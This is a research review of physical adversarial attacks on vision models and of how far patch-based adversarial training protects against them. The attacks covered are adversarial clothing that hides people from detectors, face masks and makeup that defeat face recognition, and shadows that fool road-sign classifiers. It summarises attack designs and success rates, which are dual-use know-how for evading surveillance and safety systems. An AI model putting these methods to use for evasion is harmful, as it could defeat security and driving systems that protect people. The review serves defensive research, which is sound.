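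*The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that a patch-detecting classifier, trained on one patch with random noise added, was 79.81% accurate on nine other patches with unfamiliar types of noise. Detecting a patch is only part of a defence, though. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, the method that located patches most accurately was not the best at stopping the attacks.

### Eyeglasses, stickers and face masks

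The broadest test of DOA against different kinds of patch is *FACESEC*, which retrained five face recognition systems with DOA and attacked each in three ways. The first put a pattern on an eyeglass frame. The second put stickers on the forehead and both cheeks, covering about 20% of the image. In both, the attacker could choose every pixel of the patch. The third coloured a face mask with a 16 by 8 grid of blocks, because cloth cannot reproduce fine patterns.

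Before retraining, an attacker with full knowledge of the system succeeded at least 94% of the time with any of the three. After retraining, mask attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five systems, including VGGFace, the network that DOA protected well against glasses and stickers. FaceNet showed the reverse, with the success rate of masks falling from 100% to 24% while glasses and stickers remained considerably more effective. Each test used only 100 photographs, one per person, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

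Size could explain much of the failure against masks. Before the program bends it to fit the face, the grid fills a rectangle of 160 by 80 pixels, about a quarter of the image. At that coverage, the DOA model's accuracy had already collapsed in the patch-size test by Wu and colleagues. A mask also hides much of the face, but this cannot be the main reason the attack worked so well on undefended systems, because masks designed without any knowledge of the target system succeeded only 26% to 30% of the time.

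The coarse grid alone does not put the attack outside DOA's perturbation set, because DOA's rectangles may contain any colours, including large blocks of a single colour. The grid could still matter in practice, because DOA's training attack adjusts each pixel separately and may rarely produce such blocks, which would leave the model with little training on them. An experiment by Metzen and colleagues supports this idea. Their model trained with a library of noise-started patches was 56% accurate against noise-started patches and 26% accurate against patches without fine detail.

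Neither explanation accounts for FaceNet, which resisted most of the same large, coarse masks. *FACESEC* concludes that the benefit of DOA depends on both the attack and the network's design, but it does not identify what made FaceNet different. A good result on one network is therefore weak evidence that another will do well, even with the same training method and attack.

The mask was also a strong attack on undefended systems. Even when one pattern had to work on 20 different faces, masks fooled these systems 56% to 91% of the time. Under the same condition, stickers never fooled the three ArcFace systems, but they fooled VGGFace 9% of the time and FaceNet 61% of the time.

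The face-mask attack is a patch attack rather than a natural-feature attack, even though people often wear face masks, because the attacker adds a bright artificial pattern to a bounded region and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. DOA's failures here occur because the training patches differ from the test patches in size and perhaps content.

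## Patterns that cover clothing: the closest direct test

The face masks that defeated most of the DOA-trained systems in *FACESEC* covered about a quarter of the image, but a patterned shirt and trousers can cover most of a person. In a texture attack, the attacker chooses the pattern over most of an object's surface. Attackers who use clothing usually aim to hide the wearer from a person detector. Clothing attacks are the closest to a direct test of whether patch training protects against anything other than patches, because one group of researchers trained a detector on patches alone and then attacked it with clothing patterns designed against it.

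### From a patch to a whole garment

A patch on the front of a shirt works best when the wearer faces the camera. When the wearer turns, the camera sees only part of the patch, and folds in the cloth distort it. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with AdvTexture, a repeating pattern that covers the whole garment. Any patch-sized piece of the cloth should fool the detector, so the attack depends little on which part the camera sees.

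Covering a shirt with copies of an ordinary patch works less well than covering it with AdvTexture. AdvPatch, a printed patch from 2019 that hides people from detectors, lowered the average precision of the YOLOv2 detector from 1.000 to 0.352. Pasting randomly cut pieces of tiled AdvPatch copies onto people lowered it only to 0.827, probably because a random piece usually contains parts of several copies. Random pieces of AdvTexture lowered it to 0.362, almost as much as the complete AdvPatch did.

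The researchers also had clothes made from the printed cloth and filmed three people turning in front of a camera two metres away. Averaged over nine confidence thresholds, the attack success rate against YOLOv2 was 89.3% for a dress, 77.1% for a T-shirt and 28.7% for a skirt. The rate was close to 100% from the front and back and lower from the side, where less of the cloth was visible.

Other groups have also found that patterns work better when they cover more of the body. In *UV-Attack* (2025), a pattern on the upper body alone hid people from one detector 23.26% of the time, and a pattern that also covered the arms and thighs did so 84.35% of the time. In *AdvTiles* (2026), Wang, Long and colleagues repeated each of five existing patterns over a whole outfit. All five became more effective against the YOLOv5 detector, and AdvPatch's success rate rose from 12.6% to 62.1%.

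People notice AdvTexture easily, so Hu, Chu and colleagues designed AdvCaT (*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, 2023), which resembles the pixelated camouflage on ordinary clothes. The attacker chooses how to arrange a few fixed colours. When 93 people rated pictures of T-shirts for naturalness from 1 to 7, AdvCaT scored 4.89 and two ordinary textures scored 5.05 and 6.08. Real clothes with the pattern hid their wearers from the Faster R-CNN detector in 85.94% of test images, while random camouflage never did.

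The same experiments showed that AP50 can count a person as missed when the detector found them but drew too large a box. At the usual overlap threshold of 0.5, AdvTexture succeeded 99.98% of the time against Faster R-CNN. When Hu and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.1, its success rate fell to 21.73%, while AdvCaT's stayed above 99%. *UV-Attack* reports a similar drop for AdvTexture. A low AP50 under AdvTexture may therefore mean that the detector found people but drew bad boxes, whereas under AdvCaT it more likely means that the detector missed them.

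An attacker who could freely choose a garment's pattern could include any patch on that garment, so a model that withstood all such patterns would also withstand those patches. Robustness to patches doesn't guarantee robustness to full patterns, so whether it carries over to clothing has to be tested by experiment.

### How PBCAT trains a detector

In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to protect detectors against both patches and clothing patterns with a single training method, Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training. The method is "composite" because it combines strong changes in small areas with faint noise over the whole image.

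Earlier patch-training methods mostly dealt with classifiers, where one patch per image is enough. An image used to train a detector may show many objects, and each needs its own patch. For n objects, DOA would need n × (t + k) passes through the network per update, where t is the number of positions it tries and k is the number of steps it uses to optimize the pattern. With 5 objects, 10 positions and 20 steps, DOA would need 150 passes per update, while PBCAT needs one.

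It saves this time by not searching for the best position. Each object has a 50% chance of receiving a square patch, which the training program places at random, usually near the centre of the object's box. If the position were always the same, the detector could learn to work out the box from the patch. The side of the square is about 28% of the box's diagonal, so a person in a box 50 pixels wide and 120 tall (a diagonal of 130) would get a square about 37 pixels wide.

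The program then divides the square into an 8 by 8 grid of sub-patches. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, averages its size within each sub-patch, and keeps the 32 sub-patches with the highest averages. At these places, small changes to the pixels affect the loss most. Finally, the program adds faint noise to the whole image, so the total change is

δ = M·δ₁ + δ₂,

where δ₁ is the change made by the patch, δ₂ is the noise, and the mask M marks the chosen sub-patches. On the scale from 0 to 255, the patch may change a pixel value by up to 64 and the noise by up to 4.

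Li and colleagues added the noise because a small patch leaves most of the image untouched, while clothing covers a large area. Training with very large, strong patches might hide the objects the detector has to find, but faint noise can cover every object and still leave it visible.

PBCAT also uses each gradient computation to update both the detector's weights and the perturbation, so it doesn't need a separate PGD search for every update. It repeats this eight times on each batch of images, carrying the perturbation over from one update to the next. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for l-infinity training.

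PBCAT starts from a backbone (the part of a detector that extracts visual features) that has already been adversarially trained as an image classifier. Li, Chen and Hu had found in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) that such backbones are essential for robust detectors. Their l-infinity-trained detectors, which never trained on patches, are the main comparison for PBCAT.

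### The contribution of each part

Li and colleagues trained detectors on photographs of 80 kinds of object, then tested how well the detectors found people. They ran AdvPatch on real photographs and the two clothing attacks on a computer-generated person placed in front of photographed backgrounds. All the attacks in the table were adaptive. The scores are AP50 for Faster R-CNN.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
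|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches alone | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Full PBCAT, with sub-patches chosen by gradient | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |
| L-infinity noise without patches | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |

The full method did best against all three attacks. Its training included no clothing patterns, yet it raised AP50 against the clothing attacks from almost zero to 63.3 and 56.4, so robustness carried over to clothing. AP50 on clean photographs of people fell only slightly, from 96.2 to 95.4. The paper's main results list 60.2 for the same model against AdvTexture, without explaining the difference, so gaps of a few points between these rows mean little.

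Much of the protection seems to come from the noise, since l-infinity training alone did far better against clothing than ten patch defences from other groups, none of which scored above 6.0 on either clothing attack. But the benefit of l-infinity training depends on the detector. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, it scored 0.0 against AdvTexture and 0.1 against AdvCaT, while PBCAT scored 16.8 and 56.8. On FCOS, l-infinity training scored 30.1 and 17.7, and PBCAT scored 55.1 and 26.0.

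The choice of sub-patches also made a large difference. When Li and colleagues kept a random half of them instead of the half with the largest gradients, AP50 fell to 59.0 against AdvPatch, 14.2 against AdvTexture and 47.0 against AdvCaT. The random version still did much better against AdvCaT than training with a solid square and noise, so breaking up the square may help against camouflage even without using gradients to choose the sub-patches. Against AdvTexture, it did worse than the solid square and noise, and Li and colleagues do not explain why the results for the two clothing attacks differed so much.

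Other settings had similarly uneven effects. Treating every pixel as its own sub-patch lowered AP50 to 20.4 against AdvTexture but raised it slightly, to 59.4, against AdvCaT. Keeping 70% of the sub-patches instead of half gave 19.0 against AdvTexture and 43.7 against AdvCaT, while keeping 30% gave 43.7 and 52.6. Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same three attacks as in their main results, so the chosen settings may suit those attacks better than others, and a new clothing pattern could lower AP50 further.

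Training a detector on larger patches is an obvious way to prepare it for large patterns. Li and colleagues tried this with squares divided into 16 sub-patches.

| Side of the square | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| 1.5 times standard | 80.4 | 49.1 | 38.5 |
| Twice standard | 63.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 |

Larger patches lowered robustness to both clothing attacks, although the scores against AdvCaT did not fall steadily. Li and colleagues suggest that the model lacked the capacity to learn from such large changes, or that the patches destroyed too much information about the objects. For the person in the 50 by 120 pixel box, a square of twice the standard size would be about 74 pixels across, wider than the whole box. However, the patch covers only half of the square, and a change of at most 64 levels usually leaves the original picture partly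 visible. Lost information may therefore not fully explain the drop in robustness.

### The patch-only model

Li and colleagues conclude from the ablation that small adversarial patches alone do not prepare a detector for large clothing patterns. The patch-only model's scores of 1.6 and 0.8 are consistent with this, but the model had not gained any protection against patches, so it had none to carry over to clothing. It scored 35.4 against AdvPatch, slightly less than the undefended detector's 37.3.

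The training patches may have been too weak. A pixel value of 100 could only move between 36 and 164 during training, while AdvPatch can use the full range of colours. The model also trained without a full PGD search. Weak training may also explain why DOA did so little for the face model of Yang and colleagues. The patch-only result could therefore come from weak training or from a mismatch between patches and clothing, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

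A better test would start with a detector that withstands patches well without help from noise, and then attack it with clothing. Li and colleagues did not run the earlier patch-training methods of Wu, Rao, Metzen and their colleagues because they considered them too computationally demanding to adapt to detectors. The computation required is a real obstacle with 80 kinds of object and many objects per image, but it is not always prohibitive. Metzen and colleagues had already trained a traffic-light detector with MAT.

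Li and colleagues rebuilt the patch-recognising defence Ad-YOLO on Faster R-CNN and tested it. It scored 0.5 against AdvTexture and 0.2 against AdvCaT. It scored only 39.0 against AdvPatch, so this result has the same problem as the patch-only model's.

The models trained on both patches and noise offer better evidence, because they did learn to withstand patches. Compared with training on l-infinity noise alone, training on square patches and noise raised AP50 by 16.7 points against AdvPatch, but lowered it by 5.6 points against AdvTexture and 20.1 points against AdvCaT. Similarly, squares 1.5 times the standard size gave the best score against AdvPatch but a lower score than standard squares against AdvCaT. A detector can thus become more robust to patches while becoming less robust to clothing patterns. The l-infinity detector came from a separate training run, which makes the 5.6-point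 difference uncertain, but the 20.1-point difference is harder to attribute to that.

These results do not show that patch training in general fails against clothing, because full PBCAT also trains on patches and beat l-infinity training by about 30 points against AdvTexture and 17 against AdvCaT. Whether patches help seems to depend on their shape and on how the training program chooses them.

### One outfit against nine defences

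In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern that would defeat many defences at once. They began by enlarging AdvPatch against Feature Norm Clipping (FNC), a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. At the standard patch size, Faster R-CNN kept an AP50 above 53 with FNC, compared with 37.3 without it. When they made the sides of the patch 1.5 times as long and optimised it against FNC, the defence's advantage disappeared.

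A board that size would be awkward to carry, so Zhang and colleagues moved on to clothes. Their attack could choose the colour of every point on a shirt and trousers, and the pattern didn't have to repeat or look natural. They designed one outfit against three versions of Faster R-CNN together (undefended, l-infinity-trained and with FNC) and another against each version separately. Two people wore the clothes and turned in front of a camera four metres away.

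The outfit designed against all three versions hid its wearers from the undefended detector in 96.09% of frames. It still succeeded at least 64.84% of the time against each of nine defences. SAC and NAPGuard, two defences that use a second network to locate patches, did not change the success rate. The table shows results for some of the detectors, and its columns show which version each outfit was designed against.

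| Detector under attack | Undefended | L-infinity-trained | With FNC | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.09% | 67.97% | 78.12% | 96.09% |
| L-infinity-trained | 5.47% | 76.56% | 7.81% | 64.84% |
| With FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 99.22% | 98.44% |
| With a defensive frame | 72.66% | 71.09% | 33.59% | 81.25% |

How often adversarial clothes fooled the l-infinity-trained detector depended almost entirely on what the attacker knew. The rate was 5.47% for clothes designed against the undefended detector and 76.56% for clothes designed against the trained detector itself.

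In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) combine adversarial training with a filter for suspicious patterns. They too found the trained detector hard to fool with a transfer attack, using videos of real AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes designed against the undefended Faster R-CNN. The l-infinity-trained detector reached an AP50 of 99.01 and 100.00 on these videos, while the undefended detector scored 0.23 and 5.94. PBCAT's real-world demonstration also used videos from the designers of AdvTexture and AdvCaT, apparently of clothes that nobody had designed against PBCAT. The PBCAT detector found the wearers in most frames, but this is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows the defence.

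The nine-defence study is often less relevant to patch training than its title suggests. Its adversarially trained detector was trained on l-infinity noise of at most 4 levels, never on patches. The defensive frame is a closer comparison. It is a border of pixels placed around each image and optimised together with adversarial patches, in a process that resembles adversarial training. The outfit designed against all three versions beat the frame 81.25% of the time, even though the frame was not one of its targets.

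But the frame may not have protected even against patches. In the PBCAT experiments, a detector with this frame scored 19.3 against an adaptive AdvPatch, compared with 37.3 for the undefended detector, and its AP50 on clean photographs was only 69.1. Like the patch-only model, it had little protection that could carry over to clothing.

The study gives better evidence of how much an attacker gains by choosing colours freely. In simulation, the l-infinity-trained Faster R-CNN scored 30.5 against AdvTexture, which has to repeat, and 39.6 against AdvCaT, which is limited to camouflage colours. It scored only 5.97 against the unrestricted pattern. PBCAT's scores of about 60 and 56 could also drop against such a pattern, but neither the PBCAT paper nor the nine-defence study tested this.

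How freely an attacker can design a pattern can matter more than how much area it covers. In the 2026 experiments on spectral filtering, the l-infinity-trained detector scored 55.46 against AdvPatch but only 9.59 against a larger patch on a T-shirt, barely more than the undefended detector's 8.93. The trained detector did better against AdvTexture and AdvCaT than against the T-shirt patch, although both cover more of the body. The clothing tests used computer-generated people and the patch tests used photographs, so this comparison is only approximate.

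Most of this evidence comes from one research group. Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-authored the papers on AdvTexture, AdvCaT and PBCAT, the nine-defence study, and the work on spectral filtering and on the l-infinity-trained detectors used as the baseline. This makes the results easier to compare, and the group's repeated measurements of the l-infinity-trained Faster R-CNN agree to within about 1.5 points. But the studies share much of their simulation method, so an error or a favourable assumption in it could affect all of them.

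Work by other groups supports the claim that clothing attacks are a serious threat to ordinary detectors, and suggests that AdvCaT is no longer the strongest camouflage to test against. Wang and colleagues measured success rates on an undefended YOLOv5 of 73.6% for AdvCaT and 97.5% for their own camouflage pattern. They did not try their pattern on detectors trained with patches or with PBCAT. Doing so would be a useful independent test of both training methods.

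## Attacks that change makeup, shadow and other natural features

An attacker who uses clothing still designs a pattern and adds it to the scene. In a natural-feature attack, the attacker only adjusts a property that the scene has anyway. The altered image is

x′ = T(x, a),

where T is a transformation such as relighting and a stands for the settings the attacker may choose, such as the direction and strength of the light. If A contains all the natural settings, the perturbation set is

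S(x) = { T(x, a) : a is in A }.

A patch attack has the form x + M·δ, and a single shadowed photograph also fits that form if δ is the difference between the pictures with and without the shadow. The two attacks differ in which altered images they can produce. In the shadow attack of Zhong and colleagues, the attacker measures how dark a real shadow is and then chooses only six numbers, the coordinates of a triangular shadow's three corners. An attacker with a colour patch of 100 by 50 pixels chooses 15,000 values as well as the patch's position. A shadow's effect also depends on the surface underneath. At the average shade factor of 0.43, a pixel with lightness 200 loses 114 levels and one with lightness 50 loses about 29, while a patch attacker can choose each pixel's change separately.

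Makeup needs a more complex T. In *3D-Aware Adversarial Makeup Generation for Facial Privacy Protection*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) split a photograph into the three-dimensional shape of the face and a flat map of the skin's colours. A neural network repaints the map in the makeup style of a reference photograph, and a renderer wraps the result around the unchanged shape. Here a is the reference photograph instead of a number. A change of pose would instead turn the shape and leave the colours unchanged.

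### Natural appearance and limited area

Several attacks are hard to classify. It helps to ask separately where the image changes and what the change may look like.

| Alteration | Where the image changes | What the change may look like |
|---|---|---|
| Patterned glasses | A narrow frame across the face | Any printable colours |
| Eye shadow | The skin around the eyes | Ordinary makeup colours |
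| Full-face makeup | Most of the face | Ordinary makeup colours and contours |
| Shadow on a sign | A triangle, which may be large | One factor darkens everything inside |
| Change of lighting | The whole scene | Different direction, strength or colour of light |
| Change of pose | The whole object | The same surface from another angle |

Patterned glasses are a patch attack, while a change of lighting or pose clearly is not. Some attacks look natural but still change only a small region. In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, a 2024 paper, the attacker puts a leaf on a road sign. The leaf could pass for one that fell from a nearby tree, but it covers a bounded area just as a sticker does. L-infinity noise, by contrast, covers the whole image and resembles nothing in nature.

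Like a patch, a shadow has an edge, and eye shadow could even fit inside a training patch. If DOA's rectangle, 100 wide by 50 high, covers both eyes, its perturbation set formally includes a face with adversarial eye shadow.

Light can also act like a patch. *RFLA* (2023) used sunlight or a flashlight to reflect a coloured rectangle onto printed photographs, and fooled three classifiers more than 80% of the time from two metres away. The attack doesn't touch the object, but the rectangle is more like a translucent sticker than a natural change in lighting. *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition* (2021) studied a true change of lighting, where the attack chooses the light that falls on the face. Face recognisers cope well with ordinary variation in lighting, but particular directions and strengths of light fooled them easily.

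Researchers disagree on how to categorize these attacks. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the patch formula, (1 − M)·x + M·p, for stickers, hats, glasses, projections and light on the face. Other researchers separate patches from "semantic" attacks, which change the meaningful features of a face. An attack's name is therefore a poor guide to whether patch training should cover it.

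### Makeup

The clearest test of makeup as a natural feature is *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021). The researchers allowed only everyday techniques, such as eye shadow, blush, lipstick and contouring, in commonly worn colours, and ruled out drawn shapes such as flowers or beauty marks. The ten men and ten women who took part were all on the system's watchlist. The researchers designed each person's makeup against one face recogniser, FaceNet, and tested it on another, ArcFace, so this was a transfer attack.

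The researchers first added the makeup digitally to frontal photographs. ArcFace recognised none of the 20 participants with adversarial makeup and all of them with randomly chosen makeup. The random makeup was slightly more intense on average, so heavy makeup alone does not explain the result.

For the physical test, a makeup artist copied the digital designs onto the participants' faces. Each person walked along a corridor past two cameras three times, once with no makeup, once with random makeup and once with adversarial makeup. Among frames in which the system had detected a face, ArcFace recognised the participants in 47.57% with no makeup, 33.73% with random makeup and 1.22% with adversarial makeup. Even with no makeup, it missed people in more than half of these frames, so makeup doesn't explain all of the misses in the adversarial test. Random makeup accounts for about 14 of the 46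 percentage points lost between no makeup and adversarial makeup, and the adversarial design for the rest. The effect of random makeup varied widely between participants. It cut one woman's recognition rate from 34.74% to 4.39%, while a few participants were recognised slightly more often with it.

Guetta and colleagues argue that natural makeup would not make a guard suspicious, but they did not test this on observers. They used a standard pretrained ArcFace model without adversarial training, so the experiment shows how vulnerable an ordinary recogniser is to makeup, but not whether any defence would help.

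*Adv-Makeup* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) makes a face recogniser accept one person as another by changing only the area around the eyes. A neural network generates eye shadow, and a mask limits it to that area using the same replacement formula as a patch. For the physical test, people wore the eye shadow as a temporary tattoo. This is a patch attack in nearly every respect, even though it looks like makeup, because the attacker prints a pattern and sticks it onto a small region.

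Yin and colleagues designed the eye shadow against three of four standard recognisers at a time and tested it on the fourth. On high-quality portraits, its success rate averaged about 45%, compared with about 19% for an ordinary adversarial patch. On lower-quality photographs from the web, it averaged about 13%. They also found the eye shadow more effective than patterned glasses or a sticker on a hat against two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's. They did not test any model trained to resist patches.

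A later comparison found much lower success rates for the eye shadow. In *Recoverable Facial Identity Protection via Adaptive Makeup Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested it on the same portrait collection and the same four recognisers, and it succeeded 15.8% of the time. Unaltered portraits passed as the target person 3.0% of the time. The two groups may have paired the faces differently, but the gap is so large that the original figures are an unreliable guide to the attack's strength.

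Attacks that repaint the whole face did far better in the same comparison. Two earlier methods averaged 60.8% and 68.2%, and Liu and colleagues' method averaged 88.9%. Part of their advantage comes from choosing targets with a face shape similar to the attacker's. With such targets, 11.9% of unaltered portraits already passed. The recognisers were again standard models.

These full-face methods work on digital photographs, and Liu and colleagues explain that the methods can embed pixel-level changes along with the makeup style. The image may therefore contain faint adversarial noise that no makeup artist could reproduce. If so, the attack looks natural but does not stay within the natural range of a, and part of its success may come from something closer to an l-infinity attack. The success of these methods therefore may not mean that makeup becomes more dangerous as it covers more of the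 face. Guetta and colleagues avoided such noise by using only makeup that a person could apply by hand.

The newest methods use diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. *Controllable Adversarial Makeup for Privacy via Text-Guided Diffusion* (2025) uses a written prompt to guide makeup on chosen parts of the face. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* (2025) needs no reference photograph of makeup, and *DiffAttack* (2026) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce the altered face. Such methods change the generator's compressed description of a face instead of the image's pixels, so they may also alter features other than makeup. Many of them are meant to protect people's photographs from unwanted face recognition.

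Such a change is harder to make on a real face. According to *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), recent physical attacks on face recognition often require special equipment, manufactured objects or a separate design for each person. In the corridor experiment, each participant needed their own makeup design.

### Shadows and light on road signs

Researchers have tested shadow attacks more thoroughly, including against some defended models. Zhong and colleagues attacked two road-sign classifiers, one trained on 16 types of US sign from the LISA collection and the other on 43 types of German sign from GTSRB. They left out photographs that were already dark. At the average shade factor, their shadows fooled the US classifier on 98.23% of images and the German one on 90.47%. The attack needed only the model's confidence scores for an average of about 100 trial images, not access to its weights.

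Darker shadows worked better. Success rose to 100% and 97.37% with a factor of 0.20, which leaves a fifth of the original lightness, and fell to 72.71% and 66.73% with a factor of 0.70. The shadow's shape mattered less. Replacing the triangle with a nine-sided polygon raised success on German signs from 90.80% to 97.59%, but Zhong and colleagues kept using triangles because complicated shadows look unnatural and are hard to cast.

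The researchers also cast shadows on real signs. Outdoors, the classifier misread a 25 mph speed-limit sign in all 220 frames of a video, reading it as 35 mph in 95.91% of them. In a dark stairwell with a flashlight, it misread four signs in 95% to 100% of frames. The tests covered few signs, and for the outdoor video the researchers marked the sign by hand in every frame before passing it to the classifier. A detector that has to find the sign itself might behave differently, as Lu and colleagues found with stickered stop signs.

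Using only shadows limits the attacker. A shadow could make the classifier err, but Zhong and colleagues had difficulty making it give a particular wrong answer, probably because shadows can change the image in only a few ways. The attack is also temporary because sunlight moves. In a simulation with eight German signs, each shadow worked for between dozens of seconds and several minutes.

The only defence they tested was training on shadows. Finding the worst shadow for every training image would have taken too long, so they added a random shadow instead and retrained both models.

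| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy against shadows |
|---|---|---|
| US signs, ordinary training | 99.63% | 1.73% |
| US signs, random shadows | 99.56% | 40.93% |
| German signs, ordinary training | 99.00% | 9.53% |
| German signs, random shadows | 98.91% | 25.57% |

Even models trained on shadows therefore failed on most shadowed signs. The likely reason is that their training lacked an inner maximisation, a search for the shadow that most misleads the model. Rao and colleagues similarly found that training on patches with random content gave little protection against a persistent attacker. A shadow has so few settings that such a search might be practical during training, at least for small images, but Zhong and colleagues did not try one.

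*Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (Wang, Mayor and colleagues, 2022) improved on this by giving the classifier a black-and-white map of the image's edges alongside the colour image. The network also trains on random shadows. When a shadow falls across a black digit on a white background, both get darker but the digit keeps its outline. At the average shade factor, this model classified 78.02% of shadowed German signs correctly, compared with 28.38% for random-shadow training alone in the same experiment. Its clean accuracy was about 98%.

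The edge of a dark shadow still adds a strong false line across the sign, and the model's accuracy fell from 85.46% with the faintest shadows to 75.41% with the darkest. The model's robustness probably does not come from the edge map blocking gradients, because the shadow attack does not use gradients and was run against the defended model itself. Wang, Mayor and colleagues still do not consider their model robust enough for real road-sign recognition.

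They also showed that every shadow attack fits inside some l-infinity set. Training on that whole set would be pointless, because the shadows in it leave a sign readable but the set is so large that it also includes changes that no model could be expected to read through. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, a shade factor of 0.43 can lower a pixel by up to 57. An attacker who could move every pixel that far in either direction could give the whole sign a lightness of 50, which would erase a black number on a white background.

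None of these models had trained on patches. The closest recent comparison is *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026), which tested the same road-sign models against shadows, patches of natural light such as reflections and headlights, and the printed patches of Eykholt and colleagues. The table gives the change in accuracy on German signs, in percentage points, after adding a defence. ResNet-18 is a small conventional network and ViT-B/16 is a transformer.

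| Model and defence | No attack | Natural light | Shadow | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, JPEG compression | −1.8 | −4.6 | −11.8 | +8.7 |
| ViT-B/16, median filter | −2.6 | −2.5 | −5.8 | +7.4 |
| ViT-B/16, randomised smoothing | −0.5 | +1.7 | +3.6 | −6.6 |
| ResNet-18, LAMDA | +4.0 | +3.6 | +12.5 | +4.4 |

JPEG compression and median filtering remove fine detail, which can disrupt a printed pattern. But a shadow has almost no fine detail to remove, and blurring the sign may make its dark area harder to read. On ResNet-18, three of the nine existing defences raised accuracy against patches, but all three lowered it against shadows. On the transformer, randomised smoothing helped against shadows and light but made patches more effective.

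The last row shows that LAMDA, which MohajerAnsari and colleagues developed, can help against all three attacks. It trains only on clean images and pulls the network's internal features towards written descriptions of each sign, such as a white sign with a red border and the number 50. Without any defence, ResNet-18 was 61.4% accurate under shadows and 50.4% accurate under printed patches, so it still made many errors even with LAMDA's gains.

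These results only indirectly support the idea that resistance to patches and resistance to shadows are separate properties. MohajerAnsari and colleagues excluded adversarial training because they compared only methods that train on clean images. They also used transfer attacks, which were designed against other classifiers and applied unchanged, so an attacker who targeted LAMDA itself might do considerably better.

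### Features made by image generators

An attacker can use an image generator to change a feature without specifying its settings by hand. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) altered the internal values of BigGAN, a network that generates photographs of many kinds of object. A small change to these values can produce a recognisable feature, such as coloured circles, whereas a change to the pixels usually looks like noise. They used the resulting images to fool ResNet50, a standard classifier without adversarial training.

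In two of their four attacks, the generator produces a square patch, or a piece of any shape, and the attacker pastes it onto an existing photograph. The patch covers a sixteenth of the image. It may look like an ordinary object, but this is still a patch attack even when the pasted content is natural. In one demonstration, pasting a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee changed the classifier's output from bee (55% confidence) to fly (97% confidence).

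The other two attacks, region and channel attacks, change the internal values of the image generator BigGAN instead of pasting something onto the picture. BigGAN builds a picture through layers, each a stack of grids called channels. A region attack changes all the channels within one square of a layer, and a channel attack changes a quarter of the channels across the full height and width. The generator then finishes the picture, blending the change into the scene. Channel attacks alter textures throughout the image, so they are the closest of the four attacks to T(x, a), where a is the change to the internal values. They fit the definition of a natural-feature attack only loosely, because the result may not be something a camera could have photographed.

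The evidence for the pasted attacks is much stronger. Casper and colleagues printed ten of their best patches and photographed each beside nine everyday objects. The classifier's average confidence in the attacker's chosen answer was 31%, and the results varied widely. They had no physical version of the region or channel attacks. Channel attacks were very easy to make for a single image, but it was hard to find one change that worked on all kinds of images.

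They also tried adversarial training. For each of five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers, they made 1,024 images, half of them adversarial, and trained the classifier to tell the two classes apart. They did this separately for patch, region and channel attacks. Accuracy rose by an average of 60 percentage points for patch attacks, 32 for region attacks and 33 for channel attacks.

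This shows that a classifier can learn to handle changes to natural features when it trains on them. Accuracy improved more for patches, but it also started lower and had more room to improve, so the larger gain does not mean that patches are easier to defend against. The experiment used ready-made sets of adversarial images, which is a weaker test than a new attack on the retrained model.

Casper and colleagues had almost everything they needed to test whether training on patches also protects against other types of attack. They had classifiers trained on patches, as well as region and channel attacks on the same pairs of classes, but they report each classifier's results only against the type of attack it was trained on.

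### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published a test of a patch-trained model against makeup, shadows, lighting or generated changes to features. The makeup and generated-feature attacks with full results targeted standard models, and the defended road-sign models were trained on shadows or clean images. The closest tests used the face masks in *FACESEC* and the clothing patterns against PBCAT, but both are artificial.

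The missing test would be convenient to run on road signs, because Zhong and colleagues took their datasets and network designs from Eykholt and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues tested DOA against Eykholt and colleagues' stickers. A researcher could train one copy of a sign classifier with DOA, another on worst-case shadows and a third in the ordinary way, then run the shadow attack separately against each. The researcher would first need to check that the DOA model resists patches. Otherwise, a failure against shadows would be as hard to interpret as the failure of PBCAT's patch-only model against clothing.

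A small enough shadow counts as an allowed patch, so good accuracy against small shadows would not show that protection had carried over to a new kind of attack. Shadows too large for any training rectangle would test this. Relighting the whole sign would test it more cleanly, because relighting has no edge and leaves no region for the model to ignore.

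## The argument that patch training cannot be expected to transfer

Without a direct test against makeup or shadows, the main reason to doubt that patch training protects against them is the way adversarial training works. The argument has three premises:

1. Adversarial training lowers the worst loss inside its perturbation set and nothing else.
2. Many changes to natural features lie outside the patch set.
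3. Nothing in the training objective forces a model to be robust outside that set.

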